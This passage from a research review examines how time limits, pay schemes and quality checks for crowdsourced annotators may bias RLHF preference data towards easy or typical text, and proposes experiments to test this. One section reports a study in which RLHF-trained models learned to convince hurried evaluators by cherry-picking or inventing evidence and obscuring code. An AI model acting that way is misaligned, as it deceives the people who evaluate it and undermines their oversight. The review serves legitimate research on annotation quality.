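Husselman and colleagues suggest that the required second look made people search for meaning in every photograph, or that the first rating changed how they looked afterwards. They propose letting people decide when to stop looking. Sixteen participants are too few to rule out a modest difference. Because complexity and meaning rose together in these photographs, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Six seconds may also be long enough to think a good deal about a picture, so testing quick judgments would require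 a much shorter first look.

### Distraction and repeated evaluation

Brielmann and Pelli (2017) distracted people with a second task instead of setting a deadline. People reported how much pleasure and beauty they felt while looking at images, tasting sweets or touching teddy bears (Lab Manager, *Beauty Requires Thought, Neuroscientists Find*). For half of the experiment, they also listened to a series of letters and pressed a button whenever a letter matched the one two places earlier. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that the pleasure of beauty requires thought, but in one of their experiments, 55% of distracted participants still found an image they had chosen for its beauty definitely beautiful.

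Even if distraction makes beautiful things less enjoyable, it may not increase the effect of processing ease on liking, because it could lower the ratings of easy and difficult images equally.

Research on repeated exposure suggests that at least some effects of ease on liking need little attention. Graf and Landwehr cite studies in which people developed positive feelings towards things they had not consciously noticed. They also review experiments by Carbon, Leder and others in which evaluating car interiors on several dimensions made people appreciate innovative designs more, but not conventional ones. This result fits the model better than Husselman's does, and it suggests that a detailed rating form could change what people like even without giving them more time.

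### From paintings to prose

Some evidence links processing ease to feelings about written material. Graf and Landwehr describe an experiment by Topolinski and colleagues in which people read sets of three words, only some of which had a hidden link ("salt", "deep" and "foam" all suggest "sea"). The readers' frowning muscles were more active after the unrelated sets, even though the readers were unaware of the difference. People may therefore respond to how well words fit together before they can explain why.

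Difficulty can also make language more enjoyable. Ball and colleagues compare the Pleasure-Interest Model with Giora and colleagues' hypothesis that people enjoy an expression when it prompts an unfamiliar response while the familiar one still comes to mind. A new twist on a stock phrase would be an example. The hypothesis is about which wording people enjoy, not whether they enjoy it less when hurried.

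Vogel and colleagues asked about the aesthetic appeal of written statements, but how a sentence looks is different from how enjoyable it is to read. Garcia-Marques and colleagues found a reversed effect of print contrast among careful students, but for judgments of truth, not liking. To test the model with prose, an experimenter could write easy and difficult versions of the same story, vary the reading time, and ask readers how much they enjoyed each version and which they thought was better.

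The results for abstract art are hard to transfer to prose. A viewer can take in a painting at a glance, but a 300-word answer takes more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace, so a hurried reader may never form a first impression of the whole. Even a fast reader has to work out what sentences mean, so the model's division between quick perception and careful interpretation is less clear for text.

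The reader's purpose also matters. Graf and Landwehr limit the model to aesthetic quality and exclude the influence of an object's content, which they say competes with aesthetic appreciation in overall preferences. Someone who asks how to reset a router wants instructions that work and is unlikely to care much about the pleasure of deciphering them. In that respect, an AI-written answer is more like the bicycles than the abstract pictures. A poem or short story is closer to the kind of object the model describes, and a patient reader might come to prefer a harder one.

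Patient readers with such a preference would not necessarily be better judges. If two stories are equally good and unhurried annotators choose the easier one 43% of the time, as in the invented example, a reward model that fits their choices will score the harder one 0.3 points higher. More time would then have replaced a bias towards easy text with a smaller bias towards difficult text.

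## Time limits and pay in crowdsourced preference annotation

How patiently annotators read depends partly on how much time they get and how they are paid. Research papers and internal documents record some time limits and pay terms. Workers' accounts provide more details, especially about commercial projects in 2025 and 2026, but these accounts are hard to check because many workers have signed non-disclosure agreements.

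### Documented limits

In 2023, Bloomberg saw documents that set deadlines, some as short as three minutes, for contractors checking answers from Google's chatbot Bard. According to OSnews, the answers covered subjects from medication doses to state laws, and the contractors had no specific expertise in them. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* puts the lowest pay at $14 an hour.

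Academic researchers also set time limits. In *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), two evaluators each compared 250 pairs of answers, with two minutes for each answer and pay based on the number of pairs. The researchers wanted to imitate users who judge quickly. They used the evaluators' choices to test finished models, not to train them.

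Other projects have annotators work more slowly. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. The annotators could check facts with a search engine but not with AI tools, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They were also asked to rate each answer on five scales and explain its helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), crowdworkers chose between two answers to questions about videos and explained their decisions, taking a median of 7 to 11 minutes.

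### What workers report

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers from April to July 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the broadest recent evidence on commercial work. Of the respondents, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. Over 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for this reason.

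In interviews, workers described losing pay when tasks took longer than the time allotted. A worker at the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone who spends ten minutes on a task estimated at five is paid for five. A former worker on the platform Outlier described projects that allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker got nothing for it.

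Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, gives a similar account of a contract that included reviewing AI outputs. The software scored workers on how long they took and reassigned a task if they ran out of time. In Fortune (2024), a Google search rater described a timer much like this, which allowed only a few minutes to label a search result.

These accounts agree on the main points, but they cannot show how common short limits are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The survey also covered content moderators, writers and search raters as well as people who compare AI outputs.

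### A reading budget

Adults typically read non-fiction silently at about 240 words a minute. Two 300-word answers therefore take two and a half minutes to read once. A three-minute limit leaves half a minute to read the request, check any facts and choose.

Many real comparisons involve more text. Answers in NVIDIA's data averaged 1,695 characters, and the conversations before them averaged 2,638. At six characters per word, including spaces, two answers and the conversation come to about 1,000 words. Coding tasks had the equivalent of about 1,260 words, and people read code more slowly than prose.

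| Text to read | Reading time | Left from 3 minutes | Left from 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 150-word answers | 1 min 15 s | 1 min 45 s | 3 min 45 s |
| Two 300-word answers | 2 min 30 s | 30 s | 2 min 30 s |
| Average NVIDIA comparison, with conversation | 4 min 10 s | Not enough time | 50 s |
| Average NVIDIA coding comparison, with conversation | 5 min 15 s | Not enough time | Not enough time |

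Bloomberg and the US survey reported the three- and five-minute limits for other projects. The table shows what these limits would mean for texts of this length, not what NVIDIA's annotators faced.

Unlike the deadlines of about a second in the truth-effect experiments, limits like these can stop annotators before they finish reading. With two minutes for two 300-word answers, a person reads at most 480 of the 600 words. If mistakes are spread evenly through the text, the annotator never sees at least one in five of them. In the choice model, that lowers the quality weight even if the annotator judges everything they read with perfect care.

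It is less clear whether unfinished reading strengthens or weakens the influence of ease. It could favor the easier answer, because a few smooth sentences may be enough to create a good impression, while finding a mistake takes longer. But people also get further through a text that reads easily, so they have more chances to find its mistakes. If they run out of time halfway through the harder answer, they won't see any mistakes in the second half, which could favor that answer.

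Annotators can save time by skimming, without missing much, if the answers are nearly identical. *PlaylistEval* underlined the differences between its two answers so annotators could go straight to them. This works less well when two models wrote separate answers that share little wording.

### Experiments on time limits in crowdwork

Time limits can make crowdworkers more accurate. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and compared their answers with those of expert assessors. Limiting the time improved the judgments, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

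Workers can often judge relevance from a headline and a few sentences, so they may gain little by reading on. A time limit may also keep them from leaving the task and coming back to it. Neither advantage helps much when they are judging an AI-written answer with a wrong figure in its last paragraph.

Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, made workers label images and short texts so fast that mistakes were inevitable. They then corrected the mistakes statistically by showing items in different orders and modelling the delay before each response. This was often about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting. The method works because mistakes caused by slow reactions fall on different items for different workers, so it would not remove a preference for easy text that most workers share.

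Sultan and colleagues, by contrast, found that a six-second limit made people less accurate at judging news headlines. The effect of a limit seems to depend on whether people have enough time to find what they need. In preference annotation, 30 seconds may be plenty for comparing two short replies to a greeting but far too little for comparing two summaries of a contract.

### Training against evaluators with little time

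Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human preferences teaches a model to get mistakes past its evaluators. They trained language models with a standard feedback method, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

After training, the models' answers convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and by about 18 points for programming problems.

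Time pressure may have contributed, but the study doesn't show how much because everyone had a time limit. It also doesn't show that people were misled because the text was easy to read. The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for their answers to the reading questions, and their programs became less readable. An evaluator with a few minutes may accept a confusing program because finding the fault would take too long.

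The models were small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Later work has tried to give evaluators better information. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed evaluators a plausible simulated outcome of a model's advice before asking for feedback. Models trained on this feedback served users better than models trained on immediate reactions. The approach suits shopping advice, where the outcome reveals the mistake, better than it suits a choice between two essays.

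### What an extra minute costs

Annotators paid per item have a financial reason to hurry even without a time limit. At $0.50 an item, an annotator who spends two minutes on each item earns $15 an hour, while one who spends four minutes earns $7.50.

| Minutes per pair | Hourly pay at $0.50 a pair | What the time allows with two 300-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 | Reading 40% of the text |
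| 2 | $15 | Reading 80% of the text |
| 2.5 | $12 | Reading everything once |
| 4 | $7.50 | Reading everything and checking for 1.5 minutes |

*A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026) paid students $0.50 per example, a realistic rate for small studies. Its coauthors first did the task themselves for six hours to make sure that the rate came to at least the minimum wage. This is a sensible precaution, but researchers who know their materials may work faster than the people they hire, and an annotator who took twice as long would earn half the intended hourly wage.

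The risk of rejection gives annotators a reason to slow down. Suppose a client accepts all the work of an annotator who takes four minutes per pair but rejects some of the work of one who takes two. The faster annotator still earns more per hour if the client rejects less than half of their work. A lower rejection rate could outweigh the gain from speed if rejections also put future work at risk.

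Hourly pay weakens this incentive but does not always remove it. The Telus worker was paid only up to the estimated time for each task, so each task in effect had a fixed price. An undated advertisement for a search-rating job, *Content Reviewer*, gives estimated earnings of $14 an hour but bases pay on completed tasks, so a rate that looks hourly may be a piece rate converted using an assumed working speed.

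### How much annotators earn

Pay varies widely. Workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity reported a median of $15 an hour. Crowdworkers earned an average of $8.23 an hour for *PlaylistEval* and about $15 an hour for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). Each preference annotation session for *Artificial Hivemind* had 20 pairs.

Specialists earn far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports typical rates of $100 to $150 an hour for legal experts recruited by the company Snorkel AI. They could spread the work over several sittings and skip tasks outside their field. Lawyers from participating firms did the same work unpaid, through their firms' pro bono programmes.

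AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026. This is more than three times the figure in the 2025 survey, but the two aren't directly comparable because the listings include coding, medicine and other specialist work, and show what platforms offer rather than what people earn. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found that advertised rates for US roles in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on the lowest-paying platform to $300 on the highest.

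Unpaid waiting lowers workers' effective hourly pay. In the US survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when no tasks were available. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 an hour and waits another eight hours unpaid earns about $11.75 an hour overall. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which workers in the Global South spent 34% of their platform time unpaid. At that share, a nominal $15 an hour would be worth just under $10.

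Waiting for tasks could also affect the quality of judgments. A person who has waited unpaid for an hour may want to finish as many tasks as possible before the tasks run out, even if each one has a generous time limit. There appear to be no experiments on this in preference annotation.

### Checks, rejection and suspension

To catch careless work, researchers often include questions with obvious answers or show the same pair twice. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026), workers judged which of two work tasks takes longer. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than one of eight easy practice questions wrong, or who contradicted themselves on more than two of five pairs shown a second time in reverse order.

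Five repeated pairs are far too few to identify someone who clicks at random, because that person has a 50% chance of passing with two or fewer contradictions. The eight easy questions are a much stronger check, since the same person has only a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven right.

Workers who fail a quality check can go unpaid. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), workers on one platform received about $4 for each accepted survey of 20 conversations, or 20 cents a conversation. The researchers rejected a survey as illogical if the worker answered that a chatbot should look up fresh information after a short delay but not after a long one.

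Commercial rules are often less transparent. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) criticises platforms that let clients set pay, grant bonuses and reject work in ways that seem arbitrary. In the US survey, 86% of respondents found the criteria for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay.

People who don't know why they might lose their work may slow down and check everything. They may also try to guess what reviewers want. Some turn to AI for help, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors lost their work for doing so. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better may avoid the effects of haste, but the data then records the chatbot's preference.

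### Rewarding agreement

When there is no answer key, a company can reward annotators for agreeing with one another. This encourages careful work if careful people tend to reach the same conclusion. Annotators can also earn more by predicting the common choice.

Take the earlier invented pair, in which A is better by 0.4 units and B is easier by one unit. If hurried annotators give ease a weight of 1.25 and quality a weight of 2, 61% of them choose B. Suppose a new annotator checks both answers, sees that A is better and will earn 10 cents for matching a randomly chosen colleague. Choosing A earns 3.9 cents on average, compared with 6.1 cents for B. The annotator would do better to skip the check and pick the answer that looks popular, especially if a minute of their time is worth 25 cents.

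When an annotator's colleagues are careful, with an ease weight of 0.5, the same bonus favours the better answer, A. These colleagues choose A 57% of the time, so choosing A earns 5.7 cents on average and choosing B earns 4.3. An agreement bonus therefore tends to strengthen whatever most annotators already do.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared many social and financial incentives for crowdworkers who answered questions about a website's content. Accuracy improved when workers had to think about how others would answer and their pay depended on it. Most other incentives had weak effects. The questions had correct answers, however, so a worker who expected others to be right had good reason to look for the truth.

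Companies can favour agreement by selecting annotators who tend to agree, without paying for agreement. Lodoen and Orchard (2025) report in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI selected annotators for an early model who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%). Anthropic chose people for their writing skills instead, and their agreement rate was 63%. The higher figure might reflect better judgment, clearer instructions or more similar tastes.

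NVIDIA collected three to five ratings for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If five annotators each choose between two answers, at least three must agree, so the filter always keeps three matching votes. If each annotator has a 61% chance of preferring the easier answer, the filtered votes favour it 70% of the time. The filter also strengthens good judgment, raising an 82% chance of choosing the better answer to 96%.

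High agreement after filtering is poor evidence that annotators were unbiased. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. They attribute it partly to strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to removing outlying ratings and comparisons with large disagreements.

Vendors may also influence annotators in less visible ways. Ratings from Scale AI clustered around "better", while those from Translated, which handled languages other than English, clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators to give stronger judgments. The prompts also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

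### Experiments on pay

Higher pay does not reliably improve the quality of work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that crowdworkers completed more tasks when they earned more per task, but did not do them better. People on higher rates also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than people on lower rates.

The way workers were paid mattered more. Mason and Watts found that a quota, which pays only after a worker has completed a set amount, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. A quota might not have the same benefit in preference annotation, because a worker can complete any number of pairs just by clicking.

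Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tested bonuses for good work. The bonuses improved quality on some tasks, such as proofreading, but not on others. They concluded that a bonus helps only if it is large enough for workers to notice and extra effort leads to better results. They also found signs that workers treat ordinary pay as partly dependent on quality, because they expect clients to reject very poor work.

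This helps explain why bonuses for accurate truth judgments made so little difference. Preference annotation is probably more like proofreading when one answer contains a mistake that a search would reveal. A bonus can improve judgments less when two poems are equally good and one is easier to read.

### A model of annotators' incentives

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues ask how a company should pay annotators when it can't observe their effort. They assume that an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η, called the commitment level, and otherwise flips a coin. A careful choice is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. More commitment requires more effort from the annotator and makes the data more valuable to the company.

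The company can estimate η by having an expert judge some of the same pairs. The chance that they agree is:

P(annotator and expert agree) = (1 + *c*η) / 2

Here *c* measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way. If each has a 70% chance of choosing A, *c* is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A fully committed annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, a company would have to inspect 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to assess commitment with reasonable confidence. Even this assumes that the inspector knows the true preference probabilities.

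Liu and colleagues therefore favour showing annotators the same pairs twice:

P(same choice both times) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

The term δ allows for careful people who change their minds. In the main simulations of payment schemes, Liu and colleagues set it at 0.02, so a fully committed annotator repeats a choice 99% of the time. They assume that each person's taste stays nearly constant and that people disagree because their tastes differ.

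*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests that assumption on a small scale. Ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If all ten judged carefully, δ would be about 0.64. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, some people may have been careless, and the five-point scale included "about the same". Choices were less consistent when people had called one answer only slightly better. The researchers left those comparisons out of their model tests.

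The number of repeated pairs a company needs depends heavily on δ. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of recognising full commitment, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking 80% commitment for it. It needs about 40 repeated pairs if careful people match their earlier choices 99% of the time, but about 1,100 if they match them 68% of the time. Sampling error alone means the 68% rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Even at 79%, the company would need roughly 350 pairs.

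Liu and colleagues compare two ways of turning this measure into pay. A binary contract pays a fixed bonus to annotators who match enough of their earlier choices. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the share of matches. Both contracts fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe η directly, because annotators dislike risk and a noisy measure makes their pay uncertain.

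If *n* is the number of repeated pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) for the binary contract and 1/*n* for the linear one. Increasing *n* from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its previous size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on the 1/*n* rate. For annotators who care only about their average pay, a suitable linear contract reaches the ideal despite the noise.

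These results come from proofs and simulations, not from a trial with paid annotators. The model assumes that commitment is the same for easy and hard pairs, that the company knows how annotators weigh money against effort, and that the number of pairs is fixed. Annotators paid per pair choose how many pairs to do as well as how carefully to work, so fixing the number leaves out their main financial reason to hurry.

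A bonus based on repeated pairs does not discourage a consistent preference for easy text, because repeated pairs cannot reveal it. Annotators also lose bonus money when they find a mistake and change their first choice. A company could reduce these problems by adding some pairs in which the easier answer contains an expert-confirmed error, and basing part of the bonus on those pairs.

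## Tests of whether hurried annotators favour easy, typical text

No published study appears to have randomly assigned annotators different time limits and measured whether haste made them favour easier text. The closest experiments either limited everyone's time or used other tasks, such as judging single statements. In preference data, people seem to lean towards typical text when answers are similar in quality, but the projects that collected these data did not vary the time allowed.

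### How researchers estimate typicality bias

Measuring typicality bias requires pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in how typical they are. Zhang and colleagues looked for such pairs in HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness score. They calculated each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under a base model, then used logistic regression to test whether the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness score.

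It did with both base models they tried. They also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness instead of requiring a tie.

| Base model | Pairs | α (standard error) | Odds ratio per standard deviation | Rise in win rate from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Tied on correctness | 0.57 (0.07) | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Tied on correctness | 0.65 (0.07) | 1.47 | 19 points |
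| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted | 0.46 (0.05) | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted | 0.49 (0.05) | 1.83 | 29 points |

Among the tied pairs, annotators prefer an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other about 59% of the time. The odds ratios are higher for the full set because its answers differ about twice as much in typicality, so one standard deviation is a larger difference.

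These values of α cannot be used directly in the formula for how training sharpens a model's outputs. In that formula, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas in the regression it multiplies the average log-probability per token. For two answers of 300 tokens each, an α of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0019 on the total.

### Whether the estimate reflects a taste for easy text

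Two answers with the same correctness score may still differ in completeness or organisation, and a clear answer that keeps to the subject is probably both more helpful and easier for a model to predict. The regression did not adjust for length either. Some of the apparent typicality bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for better answers. The bias may also be underestimated. If typical text seems more correct than it is, raters will have given it inflated correctness scores, and matching on those scores hides part of the bias.

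Zhang and colleagues also examined four other datasets with five smaller base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability 54% to 62% of the time. The researchers could not match these pairs on quality, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. GPT-4 labelled one dataset, and another had labels from mixed sources. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which AI judges favoured text they could easily predict, whoever had written it, so a typicality bias in AI-labelled data is poor evidence about people.

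*Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites research in which the quality of generated text fell at both very high and very low probabilities. If many of the least probable answers are garbled, a linear regression will count a sensible dislike of garbled text as typicality bias. Researchers could check this by removing the garbled answers or allowing for a curve. Nobody appears to have re-estimated α with independently checked quality.

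A text's probability under a language model is also only a proxy for how easy the text feels to read. A standard clause from a software licence is easy for a model to predict but hard for most people to read. A joke with a surprising last word may be easy to read but hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on several psychological findings besides processing ease, including people's liking for things they have encountered before. Annotators might therefore prefer typical text without finding it easier to read.

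Sameness in a finished model's outputs is even weaker evidence that hurried annotators favour typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that training a model on example texts, with no preference choices, can leave its outputs less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the dataset.

### A proposed audit of annotators' states

Haste is one of several working conditions that annotators may share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to study such conditions in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses preference annotations to train a model. The paper defines a rater state shift as a systematic, lasting change in an annotator's state, such as mood or attention, caused by working conditions. The shift becomes a rater state confound when a recorded choice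 reflects that state instead of a stable judgment of the answers. When these confounds are correlated across many annotators, they produce correlated rater state bias.

They describe the average effect with a simple formula:

share choosing an answer = *p*₀ + *f* × δ

Here *p*₀ is the share without any shift, *f* is the fraction of annotations made in the shifted state, and δ is how much that state changes the chance of choosing the answer. If 20% of annotations come from strained annotators who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose it, the overall share rises by 3 percentage points. For haste, *f* could be the fraction of annotations made under a tight time limit and δ the change in preference for the easier answer.

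Correlation between annotators' answers does not change the average shift, but it makes the data less informative. If annotators work in groups of *n* and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures for illustration and note that nobody has measured the correlation among preference annotators.

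They hypothesise that annotators under sustained emotional strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional reassurance. The audit looks for this pattern in models' answers to 200 prompts, divided equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how early reassurance appears and how often an answer reassures the user compared with suggesting other help. If they are right, the pattern should be stronger for distressing prompts than for neutral ones.

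Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results and no measurements of human annotators. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of one model, Tulu 3 8B. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons used to train that model. The pilot could show whether the text measures are reliable, but they acknowledge that showing that annotators' states influenced a model would require data on individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

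They suggest that companies with such data look for changes in annotators' choices during a session or after a change in policy. This advice would also suit a study of haste. A company that shortened its time limit on a known date could compare the ease weight before and after, but it would have to check that the tasks, the annotators and the models under comparison did not change at the same time.

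### Whether annotators have preferences to report

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often give answers without having a genuine preference. They name time pressure as one cause of satisficing (settling for a good-enough answer) and say hurried annotators may rely on superficial features. They recommend realistic time allowances, checks on unusually fast work, and pay that does not penalise careful thought.

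This is sensible advice, but the paper contains no timing data. To support its claim that time pressure encourages snap judgments, it cites Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 work on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, and a 2022 paper on training an AI assistant. Neither is an experiment on annotators' time limits.

The paper's own evidence concerns inconsistent ratings. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, one person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the figure does not show how common the problem is. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, they compared 281 pairs of ratings,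 each given by one person to two wordings of the same request. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs.

Haste could cause some of this inconsistency, but so could boredom, a misread question or a change of mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain it, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. They also found that the more inconsistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half. Inconsistent judgments can therefore lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. In preference annotation they might lean towards easy text, but neither dataset was used to test that.

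### What response times can show

Annotation software often records how long each choice takes, but choices can be fast for different reasons. An annotator may decide quickly because one answer is plainly better or because they barely read either. Easy texts also take less time to read, and practised readers read everything faster. A simple comparison of fast and slow annotations can't separate these reasons.

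A diffusion model, like the one fitted to truth judgments, makes the problem clearer. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, evidence builds up at a rate *v* equal to the difference in reward between the two answers. If each boundary is a distance *a* from the start and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then:

P(choose the better answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*))

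average time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The paper sets *a* at 0.5, which makes the choice probability the same as in an ordinary reward model. The example below uses invented reward differences. In it, the hurried annotator decides on less evidence, so *a* is smaller.

| Annotator and pair | *v* | *a* | Average time | Chooses the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, close pair | 1 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% |
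| Careful, clear pair | 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Hurried, close pair | 1 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 67% |

The careful annotator judging a clear pair takes as long as the hurried annotator judging a close pair, but the careful annotator is nearly always right, while the hurried one is wrong a third of the time.

The model also shows that settling for less evidence need not favour easy text. If *v* is the weighted sum of the differences in quality and ease, closer boundaries reduce the influence of both differences on the choice by the same proportion, which is the "pure noise" case. Ease gains influence relative to quality only if something else changes, such as the annotator leaving part of the text unread or starting with a lean towards the easier answer.

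Recent work on preference learning uses response times to estimate how strong a preference is. Choices alone reveal little about preference strength when one answer nearly always wins. In the model above, doubling the reward difference from 4 to 8 raises the better answer's win rate only from 98% to almost 100%, but halves the average response time. This helps explain why *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found response times useful for strong preferences and of little value for weak ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also combines response times with choices, and notes that they take almost no effort to collect. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model that learns from a few example choices cannot adapt to every new type of person, and shows that adding response times removes this obstacle.

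These methods treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, so they could give extra weight to careless choices when annotators are hurried.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid some of these problems by comparing response times only within groups of similar choices, such as those by one annotator about texts of similar length. In simulations, their method matched the accuracy of a standard reward model while using 61% to 83% as much data. It did not work with the real response times in MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues think this may be because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, so the recorded times cover much more than the decision.

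Agreement between annotators was a better sign of preference strength, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But this method, like others that reward agreement, could strengthen a typicality bias that annotators share.

A fast annotator is not necessarily careless. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median times for comparing two stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the data from one notably fast annotator because this person was a professional reader, worked at a steady pace and did not skew the results. Those are good reasons, but comparing one annotator with the rest cannot reveal a bias they all share.

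### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate haste from other causes of fast choices, researchers would have to assign time limits at random. They could take 300-word answers to a range of requests and write an easier version of each with the same claims. Each answer and its easier version would form an equal-quality pair. For conflict pairs, they would add a factual error to the easier version. A few pairs in which both answers are equally easy but one has an obvious error would help identify people who guess.

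Experts with no time limit would check the quality of every version. They should verify each claim separately, because an overall rating could reflect their own preference for easy text. Other readers would rate how easy each version felt to read. Some pairs should differ in rated ease but not in probability under a base model, and others the reverse, to show whether annotators respond to ease or to probability.

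The experiment could compare three time conditions: no limit, three minutes and 90 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed, annotators need two and a half minutes to read both answers, so most could finish in three minutes but not in 90 seconds. Without a limit, they may take much longer. Comparing two long answers to difficult requests took 419 seconds on average in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025). Placing half the errors early in the answers and half late would show whether hurried annotators miss errors because they never reach them.

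Within each time condition, half of the annotators would earn a fixed amount per pair and the other half would earn an hourly wage. The researchers should assign the type of pay after people sign up, so that it does not affect who takes part. They should also report how many people in each group quit or ran out of time, because losing the slowest readers from one group would spoil the comparison.

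The analysis would add the effect of the time limit to the choice model:

log-odds of choosing A = (*q* + Δ*q* × *H*) × quality difference + (*e* + Δ*e* × *H*) × ease difference

*H* is 1 for annotators with a given time limit and 0 for those without one, so Δ*q* and Δ*e* are the changes in the two weights. Extra noise shrinks both weights, so the main test would be whether (*e* + Δ*e*)/(*q* + Δ*q*) is larger than *e*/*q*. If this ratio rose only in the 90-second group, and mainly for pairs with errors late in the text, the likely reason would be that annotators had not read to the end. Ratings of ease from readers under the same limits would show whether haste also shrinks the difference in how easy the two texts feel to read.

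Detecting a modest change would take a fairly large study. If a time limit raised the ease weight from 0.5 to 0.75, the easier text would win 68% of equal-quality pairs instead of 62%. An 80% chance of detecting this change requires about 1,100 independent choices in each condition. If each annotator judges 20 such pairs, and choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the requirement roughly doubles to 2,200 choices, or 110 annotators per condition. Testing whether the type of pay changes the effect of the time limit by the same amount would take about four times as many people.

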